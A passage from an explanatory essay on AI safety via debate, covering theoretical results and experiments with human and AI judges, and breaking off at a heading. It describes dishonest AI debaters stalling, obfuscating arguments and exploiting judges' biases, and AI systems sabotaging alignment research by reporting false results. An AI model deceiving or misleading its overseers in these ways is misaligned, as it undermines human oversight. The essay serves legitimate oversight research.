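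The results on games are more relevant to training debaters, who also learn tricks by using them. Debaters have the advantage of hearing opponents expose those tricks. But their feedback comes mostly from winning and losing, so they learn to recognise sound arguments only to the extent that sound arguments win. The experiments suggest that a coach teaching students to find flaws should mix good arguments with the bad ones and tell the students afterwards which were which.

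The evidence is less clear on how long any distrust would last. In one of the 2021 experiments, players became more likely to reject headlines, but the effect had faded nine weeks later. In the other, where participants took repeated tests, it was still present after 13 weeks. A student who spends years in debating clubs gets far more practice than someone who plays a game once, so these experiments may underestimate both the harm and the benefit.

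## Why might debate between AI systems favour honest answers, and where does the argument fail?

Unlike students who debate, who also learn from coaches, friends and books, an AI system trained by debate would learn mainly from which answers win. The training would therefore make it honest only if honest answers usually win. Since 2018 researchers have proved that honest answers do win when the debaters and the judge are idealised in certain ways. Real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes, and in most of the later theory researchers try to deal with one of these two problems.

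### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues started from the fact that people can often check work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but it might also invent some, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The two systems keep responding to each other until the dispute comes down to a statement that the human judge can assess without help.

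"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali by mistake, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

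The systems would learn by self-play, in which copies of the same system compete and the winner gets the reward. Go programs have reached superhuman strength this way, because each improvement gives the other copy a stronger opponent. Unlike barristers and tournament debaters, Alice and Bob choose what to argue for, and may both give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that the two will compete to tell the truth convincingly. This hope depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

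Irving and colleagues give some reasons to think that debate favours honest answers. In an informal game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge, and one of them had to lie about which animal it showed. Each could reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green above or below it. There isn't, so the liar needs another story, which has to fit even more facts. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they didn't test this formally.

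They did run an experiment with programs. The judge was an image classifier that could recognise a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one each claimed a digit, then took turns revealing pixels until each had shown three. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible wrong digits succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. The liar could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, so this was the kind of contest Milgrom and Roberts modelled.

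### One disputed path through a million parts

A debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone, such as how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. The correct answer is 82,025, but suppose Alice says 82,026. The judge can test whether any one number is prime but has no time to test a million of them.

Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635. Her two figures must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. If she gave 43,391 for the lower half, she now has to split that half in two, and again at least one of her figures must be wrong. After 20 splits a single number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

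Splitting every part of the range in two, 20 times over, would produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, final parts. The judge has done 20 additions and checked one part. If Alice had given the right total and divided it correctly, any path Bob chose would have ended at a correct number.

The procedure is efficient only because Bob knows which half contains the mistake. A judge who checked one part at random would have about one chance in a million of finding it.

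### What the theorem proves

Computer scientists classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one AI adviser, the judge can also answer questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues show that with a debate, the judge can in principle answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

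The proof rests on a likeness between debates and logical formulas. In a debate where each side makes one statement, the answer is "yes" if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. The formula means that Alice can make a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

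The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing this takes, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. In the example, Bob could count the primes to find out which half was wrong. If the range covered every number of up to 100 digits, the debate would still take only about 330 splits, but Bob would have no known method of finding the wrong half.

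The facts that debaters reveal must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

### When the debate is too short

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model in which debaters can reveal only true facts, a few at a time. A false answer can still win if the debate ends before enough facts have come out.

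Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 100 of its bolts are sound, and each bolt has a 99% chance of being sound. The judge therefore starts out giving the bridge a 37% chance of being safe. If one bolt is loose, the debater who says "unsafe" shows it to the judge and deserves to win. If every bolt is sound but there is only time to show ten, the judge's estimate rises only to 40%, and "unsafe" wins again. A system trained on such debates would learn to call every bridge unsafe.

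Kovařík and Carey also point out that debaters may have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall. For example, a debater who is about to lose might bring up a rust stain that would take the rest of the debate to explain.

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit that a question is too hard, provided they can defend this. If Alice thinks a game will last longer than the 100 moves a debate allows, she can say so and then try to prolong it while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob succeeds, the question was answerable. But Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Training would then reward systems for arguing, as Sextus Empiricus did, that we should suspend judgement on every question. Developers would notice if the systems always claimed that questions were unanswerable, but it is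 harder to tell whether a particular claim is justified.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe debates in which people argued over physics problems. The dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and changed the meaning of their words partway through. The researchers added rules to counter this. One rule, meant for AI debaters, saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't adjust the meaning to suit later arguments because it has no access to them.

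But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a wrong answer chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues for this claim, then repeats the process. After ten such claims, if they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. He has almost certainly used a false claim to support his answer, but neither he nor his opponent knows which one it is.

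Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors. A dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof that the quick test works must contain a mistake, though he can't tell where.

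Barnes and Christiano accept that this particular trick probably wouldn't work for long. The judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so an opponent should be able to find any flaw in the proof. If the opponent doesn't name one, that is evidence that the proof is sound. In the physics debates, however, Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of a single mistake.

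### The judge's dilemma

Suppose an argument has a million parts, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks 100 parts at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the false one. A sound argument of the same length would always pass. The judge can therefore barely tell the two arguments apart (d′ is close to zero), and can only choose the threshold for accepting them.

If the judge accepts arguments that are too long to check, AI systems in training earn rewards for deceptive ones. If the judge rejects them, sound arguments lose too, and general distrust becomes part of the procedure. Rejection is the safer mistake in training, but it defeats the purpose of debate, which was to let people rely on reasoning too long for them to check.

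Barnes and Christiano think the loss would be serious. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something because of long experience, even though they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. For example, a doctor may recognise a rare disease from having seen it 30 times. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify, which is far less than PSPACE.

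### Making honesty affordable

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater could need to do an impossible amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for rules that let the honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing, even if the liar has far more.

Suppose people could settle a question by following a procedure with 10,000 steps, some of which call for human judgement, but doing so would take too long. Alice instead writes out every step, including the judgements she says people would have made. Bob goes through the same procedure and points to a step she got wrong, and a person checks that step. An honest debater only has to carry out the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whoever argues for the correct answer can always expect the larger reward. Their results also cover procedures that involve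 chance, which the 2018 method for checking simulations could not handle.

The method works only if an AI system can write out the whole procedure in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible even when the system's own route to the answer is short, because the version for people can be vastly longer. Debaters would then have to split the problem into smaller ones and explore only part of it, as in the prime example, which brings back obfuscated arguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes how a dishonest debater, using a strategy that needs little computation, can force an honest opponent to tackle a problem it cannot feasibly solve.

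### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judge eventually assesses one of the claims.

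If Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors, Bob no longer has to say whether the mistake is above or below X. He can give each half of her argument a probability of about 50%, while saying that they can't both be true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can only guess whether an estimate is too high or too low. She is right about half the time and gains almost nothing on average. The researchers prove that whenever Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that achieves this with about as much computing as hers.

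When Alice is honest and Bob denies her claim, she follows his false estimates down through the smaller claims. Eventually Bob or the human judge has to give an accurate estimate, which exposes the false estimate above it. The rewards grow so steeply each round that what Alice earns in that round outweighs everything from earlier rounds.

But an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates can't overturn its conclusion. A true claim might depend on 100 independent steps, all correct. Bob can say each step is 99% likely to be true. He is wrong by only one percentage point each time, which a human judge could hardly detect, but together his estimates imply the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true.

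Suppose a claim rests on three independent measurements and is true if at least two of them are right. If each is 90% likely to be right, the claim has a 97% chance of being true, and lowering each estimate to 89% hardly changes this. The researchers prove that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. They don't know how many important questions have such evidence, or whether people can tell when evidence is independent. For example, ten safety tests by the same laboratory may share one mistake.

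Dishonest arguments receive little reward whether or not they are stable, so the protocol protects the judge from false acceptances. Sound arguments may still lose if they are unstable. The protocol lets some long arguments succeed that a distrustful judge would have rejected, but it doesn't help a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold.

The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. If Alice were much more capable, she might know where the error was when Bob did not, so she could exploit estimates that were only his best guess.

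### How much human time does a debate need?

Even a perfect judge can read only a limited amount. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits (yes-or-no symbols) of a debate's transcript the judge must read to reach the right answer. For questions that a debate can efficiently settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. The paper also proves that this is roughly the best possible when the answer depends on every part of the question.

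*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts the questions that humans must judge in a debate, and studies ways to keep that number small. Neither measure captures hours of work, since a single question about a drug's side effects could take a specialist a week.

In that framework, human judgement is a fixed function that answers yes or no to every question. A successful debate reaches the conclusion that follows from those answers, but the conclusion could still be false if people are wrong about the questions it depends on.

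### When people are wrong about the small questions

Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that judges might favour what they already believe. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, the other's reply may depend on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. AI systems may also learn to exploit these biases, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* discusses, citing Voudouris and colleagues (2026).

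In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial defence. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then mark up to 1% of all possible questions and decide the answer to any marked question the debate reaches. Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on a single human answer will fail, because Bob can mark that question, but one that draws on many different kinds of question has a better chance.

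Bob can't list all the questions he is marking, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate starts. Querying the copy shows whether any question is marked, and querying it on a sample of questions shows whether too many are marked. Bob would have to think through a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

Even if people are right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer towards strange ones that hardly anyone asks, and these might all fall within the 1% that people get wrong.

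The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could discover the true error rate, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgements against. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's interference. Dai offered a possible comparison with a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The relevant programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would have a very hard time even if she was right.

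Asked about the error rate, Irving said that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would give some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise the assumed error rate until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly, though he said this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much distrust is possible while debate remains useful, but not how often people are wrong. If they are wrong more often than the assumed rate, the guarantee fails.

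### Would a jury help?

Irving and colleagues' first suggestion for dealing with biased judges was to take a majority vote among several of them. If 11 jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if all 11 are wrong on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If a shared bias leaves each juror with a 40% chance of being right on a question, the majority does worse than a single juror and is right only 25% of the time.

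*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken votes varies by chance:

variance = e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If jurors have the same error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the panel's average error is inversely proportional to the number of jurors, but extra jurors make no difference once errors are perfectly correlated. With nine jurors and a correlation of 0.44, the variance is the same as with two independent jurors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of AI judges with correlated errors did worse than its best member.

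A jury offers little protection against a debater who exploits a weakness that most people share. Jurors with different training and opinions may have fewer weaknesses in common, but two people can disagree about politics and still both prefer a confident speaker.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The case has to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the work can tolerate some errors.

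To get honesty from debate, researchers need good human input and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they cannot yet guarantee either. They also need "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that training has tried enough different strategies. The theorems describe the best way to play, but a system might settle into a dishonest strategy that wins fairly often and never try the honest one that would beat it. Continued training would then have to keep the system honest while people use it. This last requirement limits what the argument can support, because a system that is honest 99% of the time may be acceptable for many small experiments but not for a single irreversible action.

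Three of the four people who wrote the safety case later contributed to a more pessimistic paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even if none attempted sabotage. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The blog version of the paper says that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. Prover–estimator debate has the same weakness, since its proof that stable arguments exist relies on independent evidence.

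At a conference in August 2026, Irving discussed these issues with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. In *Transcript* (2026), prepared by the LessWrong user gustaf, they begin by stating beliefs they expect each other to reject, and raise or lower a hand to show how strongly they disagree. Yudkowsky says that aligning AI systems far more capable than people is probably beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signals strong disagreement. They then discuss Resolution's plans and scalable oversight.

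A better theorem about debate could not by itself settle the opening disagreement. Even if honest answers win under the right rules, a company in a hurry might skip the expensive human checks or use a much weaker system as the opponent. Careful institutions would still need a way to judge long arguments whose errors nobody can find.

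## Do weaker judges decide better after reading a debate between AI systems?

The theorems about AI debate assume debaters who have learned the best way to win. Most experiments have instead used AI systems as their developers released them. The researchers tell each system which answer to defend, or let it choose one, but never reward it for winning. These experiments can show whether judges choose better after reading the arguments, but not whether training by debate produces honest systems.

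Without a debate to read, people will often have only one AI system's answer to rely on. Recent experiments suggest that they accept such answers very readily. If so, some extra doubt might help them.

### What one-sided AI advice does

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

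The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had made things up.

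The proposals were matters of opinion, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people's final views were more accurate. The AI systems' influence had also shrunk from about 13 points to 2 five to ten months later. But nobody in these conversations pointed out false claims, and people who can't spot such claims themselves need somebody else to do it.

AI answers also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask an AI system declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44%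 and 3%.

The researchers had chosen the questions and the AI system so that its answers were almost always wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Financial incentives helped a little. When people won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. The effect was just as strong when people saw the AI answer without asking for it.

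Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments measure how readily people accept AI answers but not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Several more capable AI systems answered most of the film questions correctly, so people who trusted them would often have been right. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, someone who rejects its answers at random rejects nine right answers for every wrong one. Extra doubt helps only if the system is often wrong or its mistakes are very harmful, whereas getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones helps whether or not that is so.

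### Why early results depended on a hidden text

Several early experiments on debate as a form of oversight used reading comprehension. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people answer hard questions about long texts after reading one or two turns of argument for each side. The arguments didn't help. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues got much better results from longer debates between people who had read a story and could quote from it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that language models could replace the human debaters. Human judges who had not seen the text were right in up to 88% of these debates. In the same experiments, judges who heard from a single adviser agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

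Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the text too. In the story experiments, a debater can settle a dispute by quoting a sentence that gives the judge a fact they had no other way to learn. This helps the judge find information more than it helps them reason. Someone who supervises an AI programmer, by contrast, can usually see the whole program but may struggle to notice that it will fail if a customer's name contains an apostrophe.

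Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this harder case in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. When judges could see all the information the debaters had, debate offered little benefit over letting the judges answer the question themselves.

### Judges with strong opinions

Judges in the story experiments had no opinions to overcome. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who did, using 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruiting 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge first rated a claim true or false, then questioned either two copies of the language model GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned side. All the copies could cite scientific sources.

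| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. The improvements given in the study's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, compare debate with consultancy. The mainstream figure is so large mainly because consultancy made those judges worse. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could be due to chance.

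In consultancy, where judges hear from a lone adviser, they ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about −0.7, which means that judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad but a strong tendency to accept both. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their original answer.

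Judges also had a better idea of how much to trust their own answers after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A person could score 0.25 by saying "50%" every time, without knowing anything about the question, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

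These accuracy figures combine results for true and false claims. They are good evidence that judges improved overall, but we can't tell from them whether debate also made people more likely to call claims about COVID-19 false regardless of whether they were true.

### When the judge already trusts the AI system

A consultant who argues for a random side is wrong half the time, but real AI systems are usually right more often. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The language model GPT-3.5 got 75% of the questions right on its own, and participants were accurately told that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Everyone could chat with the model before answering, and half first read a one-turn debate in which it argued for both possible answers.

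People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the model. Reading both sides made people move less towards the model's answer, and this effect was not clearly larger when the model was wrong, as would be expected from general distrust. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both sides did better on questions the model got wrong, but so would anyone who trusted the model less. Those who had read both sides also had worse Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329), but their overall accuracy didn't fall, so any increase in distrust did no measurable harm to it.

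The main experiment tested a different kind of help, suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Over several weeks, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions with GPT-4's answers and had them research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the suggestions. Those with suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done as well by copying them without doing any research.

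The research even made people surer of the model's wrong answers. Many took the lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant who couldn't resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". On questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would have helped a layperson find the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also explain an earlier success. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. But on the factual questions, people who talked to the model longer were right less often. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but they would be doing it without checking the model's answers.

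### A critic who is free to agree

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer, so it didn't have to invent objections to a correct answer. It also had no hidden text to quote, because the judge saw the problem and the whole proposed answer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids.

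The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers with how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge therefore can't score well by approving every answer. If 80 of 100 answers are right, approving all 100 gives 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

In the table, B stands for billions of adjustable internal values. "Checked" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what others had said.

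| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

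The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two gains could be due to chance.

From these results, Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections. If the critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, for example, the judge must work through the program with that input, not just note that the critic disagrees. Both conditions held in three pairings. Both failed in the two pairings without a gain, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because the conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

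Macro-F1 can rise just because a judge's approval threshold improves, so the separate error rates are stronger evidence. Adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed. Another comparison showed judges either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first statement. In the larger Qwen pairing, the statement reduced approval of wrong answers by 35 points and slightly increased approval of right ones, as would be expected if it helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

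The Opus judge had the opposite problem and tended to reject right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. When given the critic's statement, it approved 33 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones, so the statement mostly reduced its excessive distrust.

Almost all of the benefit came from that first statement. Judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the example of the holiday in Bali, a judge who stops after the first objection can easily be misled. That was less of a risk here because the critics had no reward for winning and seldom objected to correct answers. They mostly erred by approving bad answers, and a longer debate won't expose the error if both systems agree. Replies may matter more when critics are rewarded for winning.

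A second adviser without an independent view doesn't help a judge as much as a critic does. On the programming problems, adding another consultant who defended its own answer made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. When Elasky and colleagues instead replaced the 35B judge with a better 122B one, the score after consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, while the score after debate stayed at about 84%, so the critic's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. In the pairings where debate helped, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so the critic's own ability seems to limit what a judge can gain.

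In the same study, telling a weak judge to be sceptical made it overrule good answers, whereas a critic gave it something specific to check. Judges were originally told to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work out their own check. In some debates, the 35B judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected correct answers that both debaters had endorsed. Removing the sceptical instructions raised its score after consultancy by 8 points but hardly changed its score after debate.

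### Correcting false beliefs

With 507 participants, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the largest of these experiments in which humans judged AI debates. Its questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as the 3D printing of organs. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

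The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They also made sure that about half the participants held the false general belief. These two choices explain why accuracy before the debate was only 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People with the true general belief chose correctly 62% of the time, and people with the false one only 20%.

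Accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debate, and people abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong specific answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). Some of the rise could have come from confusion, because accuracy would have gone up to about 50% if the debate had reduced everyone to guessing, but guessing would also have made the two switching rates about equal. People who began with the true general belief improved too, from 62% to 70%, although neither group's change is statistically clear on its own.

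After consultancy, judges who started with the right answer were about as likely to change it (44%) as those who started with the wrong one (41%). Accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy differs by only 9 points between the debate and consultancy groups, which could be chance in samples of 80 and 92, so the way judges changed their answers is more convincing evidence for debate.

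Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. A person may learn from a debate that the United States banned supersonic flights without working out everything that follows from the ban.

Since judges had to choose one of two statements, this experiment measures discrimination but can't detect general distrust.

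### AI judges

The same debates did much less for AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not assigned them any beliefs.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

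Only the improvement of GPT-5.2 and the decline of Gemma, a small model, are statistically clear. Gemma started well above chance and ended no better than guessing. Most of these judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information, and half of what they read was a capable system's argument for a false claim. Small judges may benefit more from protection against a persuasive debater than from hearing a second debater.

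To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also told AI judges what to believe. Among judges assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

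In the COVID-19 study, giving GPT-4o judges personas seemed to help. Judges given the backgrounds and opinions of the human participants were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the study did not test an AI judge weaker than the debaters.

### Voting and discussion

Several judges may decide better than one, provided they don't make the same errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by forming groups of three people who had separately read the same debate and counting each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

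Most of those gains of nearly 20 points came from the debate, though majority voting makes them look larger than what a single judge gained. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the votes were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote exaggerates whichever way individuals lean. The debate moved individual accuracy from below 50% to above it, so voting then raised accuracy further.

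Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. After a debate, small groups discussed the question online for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy among people who discussed it with two AI systems, one arguing for each answer, rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the rise could be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges sometimes reduced their accuracy. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave one or two copies in each a false belief. When the panels had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with a true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. When the panels did not have to agree, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. A lone correct judge switched somewhat more often than a lone incorrect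 one, even though it had been more confident.

Panels of seven different AI judges improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. The judges on the mixed panels had different assigned personalities as well as different models, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement. Adding more judges made no clear difference. A developer who wants a jury of AI systems seems better off choosing different models than adding copies of one. If the judges are copies, it seems better to count their votes before any discussion.

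### Can judges tell when to decline?

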